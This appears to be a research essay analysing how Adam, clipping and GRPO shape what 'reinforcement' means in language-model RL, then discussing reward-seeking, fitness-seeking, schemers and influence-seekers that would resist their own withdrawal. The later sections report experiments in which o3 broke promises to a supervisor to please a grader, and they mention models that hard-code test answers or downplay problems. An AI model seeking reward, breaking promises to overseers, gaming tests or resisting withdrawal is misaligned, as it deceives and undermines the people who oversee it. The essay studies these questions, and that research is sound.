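The action's own advantage is inside $\hat m_j$, along with the advantages of every other sample in the batch and of samples from earlier batches. Writing out the momentum separates them:

$$\Delta\log\pi(a_i \mid s_i) \approx \eta_t\Big[\,b\Big(A_i K_{ii} + \sum_{k\neq i} A_k K_{ik}\Big) + P_i\Big], \qquad K_{ik} = \sum_j \frac{s_{ij}\,s_{kj}}{\sqrt{\hat v_j}+\varepsilon}.$$

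Here $b$ collects the factors that all samples in the batch share (batch averaging, norm clipping and the momentum coefficient), and $P_i$ is the effect of momentum left over from earlier batches. $K_{ii}$ is a sum of squares over positive divisors, so the action's own part always has the sign of its advantage. $K_{ik}$ measures how much two actions' gradients overlap, with more emphasis on weights that have small divisors, and can have either sign.

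Suppose a model has two weights and a batch has two answers, one with an advantage of +1 and one with −1. The rewarded answer's log-probability has slopes of 3 and 1 with respect to the two weights, and the penalized answer's has slopes of 1 and 2. The summed gradient is +2 on the first weight and −1 on the second, so SGD raises the rewarded answer's log-probability by $3\times2 - 1\times1 = 5$ times the learning rate.

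Now suppose that Adam's divisors are 10 and 1 because the first weight has had larger gradients in the past. Without momentum, the change is $3\times0.2 - 1\times1 = -0.4$ times the learning rate, so the rewarded answer becomes less likely. The rewarded answer contributes 1.9 to this total, but the penalized answer contributes −2.3.

Hu and colleagues saw this kind of mixing in a driving game, where they tracked the probability of slowing down behind another car. They scored each recorded step by how much it raised that probability. Early in training, the highest-scoring steps came from many kinds of traffic situations and showed either slowing down with a positive advantage or another action with a negative one. Penalties for other actions therefore helped reinforce slowing down. Later, the most influential steps came from situations like the tracked one. Hu and colleagues used plain gradients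 without Adam's rescaling, so the scores are evidence of mixing but don't show how large it is under Adam.

The formula is a linear approximation, and it may be poor for large changes such as the first training step in Gao and Gao's logic-puzzle run. The exact change is easy to measure by computing the action's log-probability before and after the update and subtracting.

### Three test cases

The first case is a GRPO batch in which every advantage is zero and there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The gradient term and the weight share are then zero too. But if the code still runs Adam, leftover momentum moves the weights, which usually changes the log-probability of the sampled actions. An answer can therefore become more likely right after a batch in which no answer did better than expected. A psychologist would not say that this answer's reward reinforced it, because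 earlier rewards caused the change.

The leave-one-out effect for this batch depends on what "leaving out" means. Deleting one sample's gradient term changes nothing because the term is zero, but replacing one of the eight correct answers with a wrong one would have given the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each.

In the next case, norm clipping shrinks a batch's gradient from length 4 to length 1. This leaves a sample's advantage unchanged but cuts its gradient term to a quarter, so anyone who equates reinforcement with the gradient term has to say whether they mean the term before or after clipping. If the batch has little effect on Adam's divisor, the sample's weight share also falls to about a quarter of what it would be without clipping.

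The log-probability change can fall by much less, because clipping the new gradient doesn't change the momentum from earlier batches. If that momentum has length 1 and points in the same direction as the new gradient, the updated momentum has length 1.3 without clipping and 1.0 with it. If the divisor is held fixed, clipping therefore reduces the log-probability change by 23% rather than 75%.

Removing a sample from a clipped batch also changes the clipping factor for all the others. In the earlier example with a threshold of 1, adding a sample with an advantage of 4 shortened the rest of the batch's clipped gradient from 1 to 0.6. Part of the sample's effect was therefore to weaken the effect of the others, which happens even with SGD.

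Finally, two samples can have the same advantage and the same log-probability gradient but occur at steps 100 and 900 of a 1,000-step run with linear learning-rate decay. Their gradient terms are equal. If Adam's divisor is the same at both steps, the early sample's weight share is nine times as large, but the divisor may differ. Ellis and colleagues showed how much a step depends on the gradients before it. The log-probability changes also depend on the other samples and the momentum at each step, so they can have opposite signs. Either sample can have the larger leave-one-out effect, depending on how strongly later training pulls the weights back.

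| Candidate | Zero-advantage batch | Batch clipped to a quarter | Equal advantages at steps 100 and 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Zero | Unchanged | Equal |
| Gradient term | Zero | Unchanged before clipping, a quarter after | Equal |
| Weight share | Zero | About a quarter | Nine times larger at step 100, with equal divisors |
| Log-probability change | Usually not zero | No fixed factor | Sizes and even signs can differ |
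| Leave-one-out effect | Zero if only the gradient term goes | Includes changes to other samples' effects | Either can be larger |

### Dividing one update among many samples

The weight share assumes that an update can be split into separate parts. This is true if Adam's divisor and the clipping factor are held fixed. The update is then a sum of one term for each sample, past or present, plus weight decay, so removing a sample removes exactly its own term.

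But the samples also help to determine the divisor. This matters most on Adam's first step, when the weight moves by one learning rate in the direction of the summed gradient, however large or small that gradient is. Suppose two samples contribute +1 and +3 to a weight's gradient. Together they move the weight up by one learning rate, and either alone would have moved it just as far. Removing either one therefore doesn't change the step, which would suggest that neither contributed.

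There are several reasonable ways to divide the movement among the samples. One is to keep the divisor at its actual value and credit each sample in proportion to its gradient. Another is to remove each sample in turn and record how much the movement changes. A third is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds the samples one by one and averages each sample's contribution over all possible orders. The table gives the credit in units of the learning rate.

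| Rule | Gradients +1 and +3 | Gradients −1 and +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the divisor fixed | 0.25 and 0.75 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Remove each sample in turn | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 |

The weight moves by one learning rate in both cases, but the credits from removal add up to zero when the samples agree and two learning rates when they disagree. The other two rules always account for the whole movement, but they divide it differently when the samples agree. Adam's formula gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, so any division needs a convention.

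The problem shrinks as the divisor comes to depend mostly on earlier gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, separate the effect of a small change in a sample's gradient into a part that passes through the first moment and a part that passes through the second. Once the bias corrections have faded, and with $\varepsilon$ negligible, adding a small amount $\delta$ to a weight's gradient $g$ changes the current step by

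$$\frac{\eta\,\delta}{\sqrt{v}}\left[(1-\beta_1) - (1-\beta_2)\,\frac{m\,g}{v}\right].$$

For a steady gradient at Adam's default settings, the bracket is $0.1 - 0.001$. The divisor then offsets only 1% of the extra push, so treating it as fixed is a good approximation. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the bracket is $0.1 - 0.05$, so the divisor offsets half of the push.

The bracket can also become negative. It is about −0.06 if a gradient suddenly rises to ten times its usual size and $\beta_2$ is 0.95. An even larger advantage would then make the weight move less at that step, although the leftover momentum would still push it further afterwards. The bracket becomes negative once the gradient exceeds 2.1 times its usual size with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, or 111 times with $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

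Early in a run the divisor has less history, so each batch affects it more. With a steady gradient and the default settings, the divisor offsets 44% of an extra push at step 20 and about 10% at step 100. If the gradients are mostly noise, as they seem to be in RLVR, the average offset is about a tenth of that. The weight share is therefore a reasonable measure for most of an RLVR run with the default settings, but a poor one in the first few steps, after spikes, or with a short second-moment memory.

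### Predicting what a sample changed

Data attribution is the study of how individual training samples affect a trained model. One simple method, TracIn, takes the inner product of the training sample's gradient and the gradient of the quantity of interest, multiplies it by the learning rate, and sums the results over the steps that used the sample. *OptiSelect* (2026) points out that TracIn is built for SGD and ignores the optimizer's rescaling of gradients.

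Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted the idea to Adam to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. They trained a model briefly on a random 5% of the data and saved a checkpoint after each pass. From Adam's moments in that run, they computed the update Adam would make if a candidate example were the whole next batch. They scored each candidate by the cosine between this update and the gradient on a few examples of the target task. They used the cosine rather than the inner product because short examples tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

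This method fixes the optimizer state at values from the short run and ignores how later training changes an example's effect. It also doesn't fully isolate the example, because the hypothetical update includes the stored momentum, which is the same for every candidate. Xia and colleagues found that training on the best-scoring 5% of about 270,000 examples often gave better results than training on all of them. The scores were therefore useful for choosing data, but comparing whole datasets doesn't test whether a score predicts the effect of removing one example.

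Deng and colleagues ran that test. Their method, AdamW-influence, uses unrolled differentiation, which treats the training run as one long formula. It computes how the final weights would change if one sample's gradient counted slightly less at one step, tracking the effect through later updates to the weights and both of Adam's moments. The method holds the content and order of all later batches fixed. It also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the reduction, up to removing the sample completely.

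They then retrained the models, leaving out individual samples, and compared the actual effects with the predictions using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted ranking of the samples is perfect and around 0 if it is no better than chance. The table shows some of their results for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
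| Small image classifier | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Accounting for AdamW improved the predictions in all 12 settings of the main comparison. This is the most direct evidence that a sample's effect depends on the optimizer and not only on the sample's gradient. Predictions were worse at higher learning rates and when more training followed a sample, because the errors of the linear approximation accumulate.

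The usual RLVR learning rate of $10^{-6}$ falls within the range tested on Llama. But the Llama run seems to have had only 64 steps, fewer than its 100 warmup steps, so the learning rate would never have reached its nominal value. Several hundred steps at the full rate would probably be harder to predict. Deng and colleagues tested only supervised training and language modelling, where removing a sample doesn't change which data come later.

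In reinforcement learning, removing one record can change all the data collected after it. Hu and colleagues avoided this by analyzing one round of PPO at a time, with that round's experience held fixed. They used TracIn's gradient products to score how each record affected either an action's log-probability or an estimate of the agent's return. Removing the records scored as most harmful improved training.

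In FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a frozen lake, the researchers estimated advantages more accurately by playing on many times from the same situation and action. They found that a large share of the harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign. So even the advantage, the simplest of the five candidates, is only an estimate of how good an action was.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several rounds in *RL-IF*. In a moon-landing game, they found samples that looked harmful within their own round but helped in the long run. They also tested their scores by removing groups of samples and retraining policies for two simulated robots over two rounds of PPO, letting the changed policy collect new experience. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

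These predictions are weak, though some of the actual effects must come from chance differences in the new experience, which no method could predict. The formulas also assume SGD, although the experiments used Adam, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Removing samples scored as harmful still cut the experience needed to reach a given performance by 43% on average across six tasks, so the scores can help improve a dataset even if they are a poor guide to the effect of any one sample.

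### What does leaving a sample out mean?

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the leave-one-out effect. One replays the same later data through the changed model, and the other lets the changed model collect new data. The two are the same when the dataset is fixed, but in reinforcement learning they can have opposite signs, as Rege proves for a learner that chooses twice between two options with random payoffs.

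Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose a lucky success makes the model try a poor method more often. If the later answers stay the same, the success leaves the method more likely than it would otherwise have been. If the model generates new answers, it tries the method more, the extra attempts fail, and training may make the method less likely than it would have been without the success.

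Rege also proves that the gap between the two versions shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learning rate is small enough and the action probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that including the effect on later data changed their correlations by no more than 0.001. But their correlations were so low that a real difference might not have shown up. Language models give many tokens probabilities close to 0 or 1, so Rege's condition on the probabilities may not hold for them.

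GRPO adds another ambiguity, because it calculates each advantage from the whole group's rewards. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. If we delete only its gradient term, the other seven keep their advantages of −0.38. If we remove the answer before GRPO calculates the advantages, the seven remaining rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing. In the second case, the correct answer's effect includes the negative terms for the seven wrong ones.

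Predicting a counterfactual is also difficult because gradients change when the weights change, whereas Kyo's replay keeps the gradients fixed. Kyo also tried increasing $\varepsilon$ a thousandfold, in addition to the ten-thousandfold increase described earlier. The row of weights then moved three to four times as far as the replay predicted, just within the factor of four that Kyo had set in advance as the limit for an acceptable prediction.

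Kyo also lowered the learning rate for that row alone. On a logarithmic scale, the row's movement fell by only 37% to 45% of the predicted amount. At that rate, a predicted hundredfold reduction would be only fivefold to eightfold. When Kyo updated a copy of the row using gradients recalculated at the copy's own position, its movement matched the real row's almost exactly in the three runs examined. The reduction was probably smaller than predicted because a row that has moved less keeps receiving pushes in the same direction for longer.

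Kyo didn't remove any samples, but the result still gives reason not to treat a sample's share of a weight change as the amount the final weights would differ without it. If an update would have been half as large without a sample, later updates may make up much of the difference.

### Is it undefined, or only relative?

One could conclude that "reinforcement" has no definite meaning unless someone specifies the optimizer and its history, just as a ship's speed has no definite meaning unless someone specifies what it is relative to. In the example with two weights, training on the same two answers, with the same advantages and the same current weights, made the rewarded answer more likely when Adam's divisors were equal and less likely when they were 10 and 1. We couldn't tell which happened from a record of the rewards, or even of the advantages and gradients.

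One reply is that reinforcement is still a definite quantity once we specify the optimizer state, just as speed is once we choose a reference point. Many causal quantities depend on context in this way. A drug's effect, for example, depends on the patient's weight and other medicines, but each patient's response is still real. Adam's moments are also ordinary facts about a training run, and engineers routinely save them so that they can resume it. Given the weights, the optimizer state, the batch and the settings, the log-probability change is a single number that we can compute.

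The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't make reinforcement one quantity.

The five candidates give different answers for the same sample even when every setting and stored number is known, as the zero-advantage batch shows. Someone who knows the optimizer and its history still has to choose how to divide Adam's first update among the samples, and whether a counterfactual run should reuse the old data or collect new data. These choices depend on the question being asked, and more facts about the run wouldn't settle them.

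A well-defined quantity can also be impossible to measure in practice. Suppose one sample changes an answer's final log-probability by 0.001, while repeated runs with different random seeds have a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the standard error of the estimated effect to half the effect's size would take about 80,000 runs with the sample and 80,000 without it. Using the same random seeds in both sets helps only until the first token differs, after which the runs diverge.

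The most useful measure of reinforcement depends on the claim. Advantages are enough to show which answers the training signal favoured. Showing that training made a behaviour more likely requires the behaviour's probability before and after, preferably over many steps so that leftover momentum matters less. Showing that particular rewards caused the change requires a leave-one-out comparison, and removing a whole class of rewards is usually more practical than removing a single one. Anyone who defines an agent's motives in terms of reinforcement also has to choose among these measures.

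## What would an agent that seeks reinforcement be seeking?

Some AI safety researchers expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. Others have suggested that an agent might pursue the reinforcement of its own actions instead. But "reinforcement" can refer to several quantities, so an agent that pursued it could have any of several goals.

### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

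The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing it without reward. He doubted that policy-gradient methods such as PPO would produce agents whose main goal is reward.

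In one of his examples, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens the computations that handle them. Training can't strengthen thoughts about reward if the network has none. If the robot works in a blue room, every success happens near a blue wall, but nobody expects the robot to end up wanting blue walls.

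A common counterargument is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about reproducing. Also, if the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for putting rubbish in the bin.

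Turner's essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He later withdrew this as not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This fairly describes the average effect, but single updates can depart from it. In the two-weight example in the previous section, Adam made the rewarded answer less likely because the penalized answer outweighed it.

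Several researchers objected in the comments. One argued that a system that understands the world well will earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour that strategy. Paul Christiano added that limited exploration would leave an agent wanting task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden said they don't match when people rate a model's answers, because the model can almost always do slightly better by predicting what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that training may not select the policy with slightly higher reward, because regularization, for example, can favour a different one. Richard Ngo agreed with much of the essay but thought Turner had put the claim far too strongly.

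A later objection comes from meta-learning, in which training produces a network that can learn. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If it has no memory and only the left lever is rewarded during training, it learns to pull left and keeps doing so after the reward switches to the right lever. If it instead has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained on many games in which the rewarded lever switches, it will change levers after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. The training algorithm can be the same simple policy gradient in both cases, but the network with a memory acts as if it were pursuing reward.

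Turner has since defended his claim by separating two behaviours that people call reward hacking. An AI could try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, or it could game the specification, for instance by writing a test's expected outputs straight into a program. He argues that nearly all known cases are of the second kind, which his essay was not about. But he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because a language model has already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, which the rubbish robot never had.

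All of this is argument. It establishes that reward need not become the goal and that it could, but not how often either happens.

### Mallen's fitness-seekers

In January 2026, Alex Mallen argued in *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that reward is only one of several goals that training could favour for much the same reasons. The argument builds on Redwood's behavioural selection model, in which a motivation leads to actions, and the consequences of those actions determine how much the motivation will influence the AI's behaviour in deployment. Motivations whose actions do well in training and testing tend to keep their influence.

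In the model, three families of motivation would do this about equally well. Fitness-seekers want influence on deployed behaviour, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward. Schemers want something else that they could achieve through that influence. An AI could also have a mix of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour.

Mallen describes three main types of fitness-seeker:

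- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. For a model solving a mathematics problem, the episode is the whole answer and each token can count as an action.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for its current action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later ones usually discounted: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$
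- A deployment influence seeker wants its own way of thinking to shape what the AI does in deployment, even at the cost of reward.

If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return. An agent that wants reward on the episode then behaves identically to one that wants return on its current action, so training can't favour either. Their behaviour can differ if the training code scores each action separately and leaves later scores out of that action's return. An agent that wanted only the return on its current action would then have no reason to help later actions score well.

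In such cases Mallen expects training to favour return over reward, because once we know an action's return, knowing the total reward doesn't help us predict how strongly training reinforces that action. But before changing the weights, the training code subtracts a baseline from the return, may clip the result, divides by Adam's running statistics and multiplies by a learning rate. If training favours goals that are closer to the weight change, it should favour the weight change itself even more than return.

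These goals would lead to different behavior in some situations. Suppose developers truthfully offered a model maximum reward for doing something that would lead them to withdraw the model. A reward-seeker should accept the offer, but an influence-seeker should refuse it.

### Does clipping give actions different incentives?

Mallen suggests that clipping advantages, as in PPO, or clipping gradients might give actions in the same episode slightly different incentives if the clipping applies to each action separately. He cites no experiment, but readers can check the reasoning using the formulas in earlier sections.

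Training favours one action over another only if it strengthens that action more. Factors that scale every sample's contribution equally, such as the learning rate or whole-batch clipping, can't change how much one action is strengthened relative to another. Per-sample clipping can change this, as can other factors that differ between samples.

The table sorts the main factors by what shares them.

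| Factor | Shared by | Can it favour one action over another in the same batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Every sample | No |
| Whole-batch norm clipping | Every sample | No |
| Adam's bias correction | Every sample | No |
| GRPO's division by the standard deviation | All answers to one question | Only between questions |
| Averaging over an answer's tokens | All tokens in one answer | Yes, between answers of different lengths |
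| Per-sample norm clipping | All tokens in one answer | Yes, between answers |
| PPO's ratio clipping | Nothing beyond the single token | Yes, even within an answer |
| Adam's divisors | Every sample, but only at one weight | Yes, if the actions depend on different weights |

Adam applies the same set of divisors to every sample, but an action that depends on weights with small divisors gets a larger push than an equally good action that depends on weights with large ones.

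Mallen's remark therefore holds for PPO, although PPO clips the probability ratio rather than the advantage. It doesn't hold for ordinary norm clipping, which scales the whole batch's gradient by one factor. Per-sample clipping doesn't distinguish between actions within an answer either, because it treats the whole answer as one sample. Ratio clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch, as in Zhang and colleagues' work.

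Even when two actions get different factors, their incentives don't necessarily conflict. Tokens in a GRPO answer share one advantage. If clipping halves one token's push and leaves another's alone, a higher advantage still strengthens both. A conflict can arise when the pushes stop growing at different points and the rewards allow for gambles. Suppose one action's push stops growing at an advantage of 1 and another's at 10. The episode can lead to a certain advantage of 2, or to a 30% chance of 10 and otherwise 0:

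| | Average push from the certain option | Average push from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Action capped at 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Action capped at 10 | 2 | 3 |

Training would strengthen the first action more if the agent took the certain option in that episode, and the other action more if it took the gamble. This is the kind of slight misalignment Mallen has in mind.

Many RLVR tasks offer no such gamble because an answer earns either 1 or 0. In the earlier GRPO example, per-sample clipping reduces the push from a correct answer from 2.65 to 1 and leaves the push from a wrong answer at −0.38. With those values held fixed, a method that works 30% of the time gets an average push of 0.03, and one that works 20% of the time gets −0.10. Without clipping, they would get 0.53 and 0.23. The method that works more often gets the higher average push in both cases. With only two possible rewards, no cap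 can reverse that order as long as a success still gets a higher push than a failure.

The whole-batch factor can favour safe strategies over risky ones across batches because it depends on what each batch contains, although it can't favour one action over another within a batch. In the norm-clipping example with a threshold of 1, an advantage of 4 produced a push of 0.80 and an advantage of 40 produced a push of 1.00. A 10% chance of 40 has the same average advantage as a certain 4, but its average push is only 0.10. This effect almost disappears in large batches. If a clipped batch contains 256 independent samples of equal size, doubling one sample's advantage lowers the shared factor by only about 0.6%.

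### Could the optimizer become part of the goal?

The best argument for an optimizer-shaped goal is that different behaviours often earn the same reward. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two styles and both earn a reward of 1. The answers' lengths, the probabilities of their tokens and Adam's divisors all affect which style spreads. A motive that tracked the change in the weights would therefore predict which behaviour persists more exactly than one that tracked reward, and training might favour it for the same reason Mallen gives for favouring a motive that tracks return.

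There are strong arguments against this. First, the model can't see the optimizer's state. The lever-pulling network could follow the rewards because its programmers fed them to it. A language model in training receives a prompt, its own earlier tokens and perhaps tool outputs, but not Adam's second moments. It may have read how Adam works, but it can't work out from that the divisors for its own weights at the current step.

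Measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues and by MiniMax suggest that the optimizer's state also varies too much to support a stable goal. A goal that fitted one run's divisors would probably fit another's badly, whereas "do well on the task" applies at every step of every run.

The optimizer rarely changes which action is best. If one answer is right and another is wrong, the right one's advantage raises its probability whatever Adam's divisors are. An agent that tried to answer correctly would make the same choice as one that tried to maximize its own reinforcement, and would need less reasoning.

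Mallen's own argument for fitness-seekers supports this conclusion. He argues that a schemer needs extra reasoning about why good performance serves its long-term goal, and that this reasoning may weaken if training never uses it. Reasoning about the optimizer may weaken for the same reason whenever it leads to the same action as trying to do well.

A further weakness of the argument from closeness is that a large change at one step, though close to the weights, isn't the same as lasting influence. Because unlikely tokens get larger gradients at the same advantage, an agent that wanted large pushes would have reason to prefer unlikely actions, and would lose interest in each one as it became likely. In GRPO, a model that answers a question correctly every time gets no push from that question, although its behaviour there is as secure as it could be.

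Of the five meanings of reinforcement, the leave-one-out effect comes closest to what persists, because it compares the final policy with and without a sample. But an agent would find this effect very hard to aim at, since even Liu and colleagues could predict it only weakly using the gradients and the recorded experience. An agent can often tell whether an answer is correct, and it might guess whether developers would want to keep a model that behaves a certain way. The quantities between those two, which the optimizer shapes most, are much harder to foresee.

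For that reason, a general wish for influence is a more plausible goal than a wish for large weight changes. Mallen thinks influence-seeking could arise directly from training, and also from developers repeatedly removing models that visibly misbehave. The second route hardly depends on the optimizer. He also suggests that clipping might favour influence-seekers, because beyond some point a higher return no longer leads to more reinforcement. But he notes that an agent could instead care about return only up to a limit. With rewards of 0 or 1, wanting to succeed would be enough.

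The optimizer could still plausibly shape a model's habits, though it is much less likely to shape its goals. A tendency that gets larger updates will grow even if nothing in the model represents those updates. For example, averaging the loss over each answer's tokens reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, which could make wrong answers longer even if the model wants neither length nor reinforcement. In Gao and Gao's experiments, a change in rounding alone altered whether a model wrote out its reasoning, which is some evidence for this kind of effect.

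### Experiments on reward-seeking

Experiments have begun to test whether models respond to what they believe earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, at four points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change about the grader, the process that scores its outputs.

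To change those beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code. The conflict between the grader and another authority matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that users want the same thing.

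On average across 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader more as reinforcement learning went on. The difference between the copies changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

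| Point in training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke the promise 87% of the time, about as often as before the fine-tuning. Most of the large gap therefore comes from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that the late model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected a reward for it.

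The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On one coding habit, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In a model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

OpenAI also found that its models reasoned more about how a task is rewarded or graded as some training of this kind progressed. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These are reasons to take seriously the possibility that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. However, the o3 results come from a single training run, and the measurements depend on fine-tuning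 that may have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change.

The honesty test doesn't settle the dispute with Turner. His definition requires a choice between reward and task completion, but breaking the promise also completed the task. One of the published transcripts comes closer to that choice. A user asked for an odd number, a stray block of text indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

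In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen says that current misbehaviour, such as hard-coding test answers or downplaying problems, is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Turner, however, would count much of the same behaviour as specification gaming, which requires no interest in the reward signal.

These results don't distinguish between the possible meanings of reinforcement. A model could have followed the grader in most of these tests whether it wanted reward on the episode, return on the action, a large change in its weights or influence in deployment. Højmark and colleagues varied what the models believed about the grader, not the optimizer or clipping used in training. A limited search found no experiment that isolates a motive shaped by the optimizer, so the cases for and against such motives both rest on argument.
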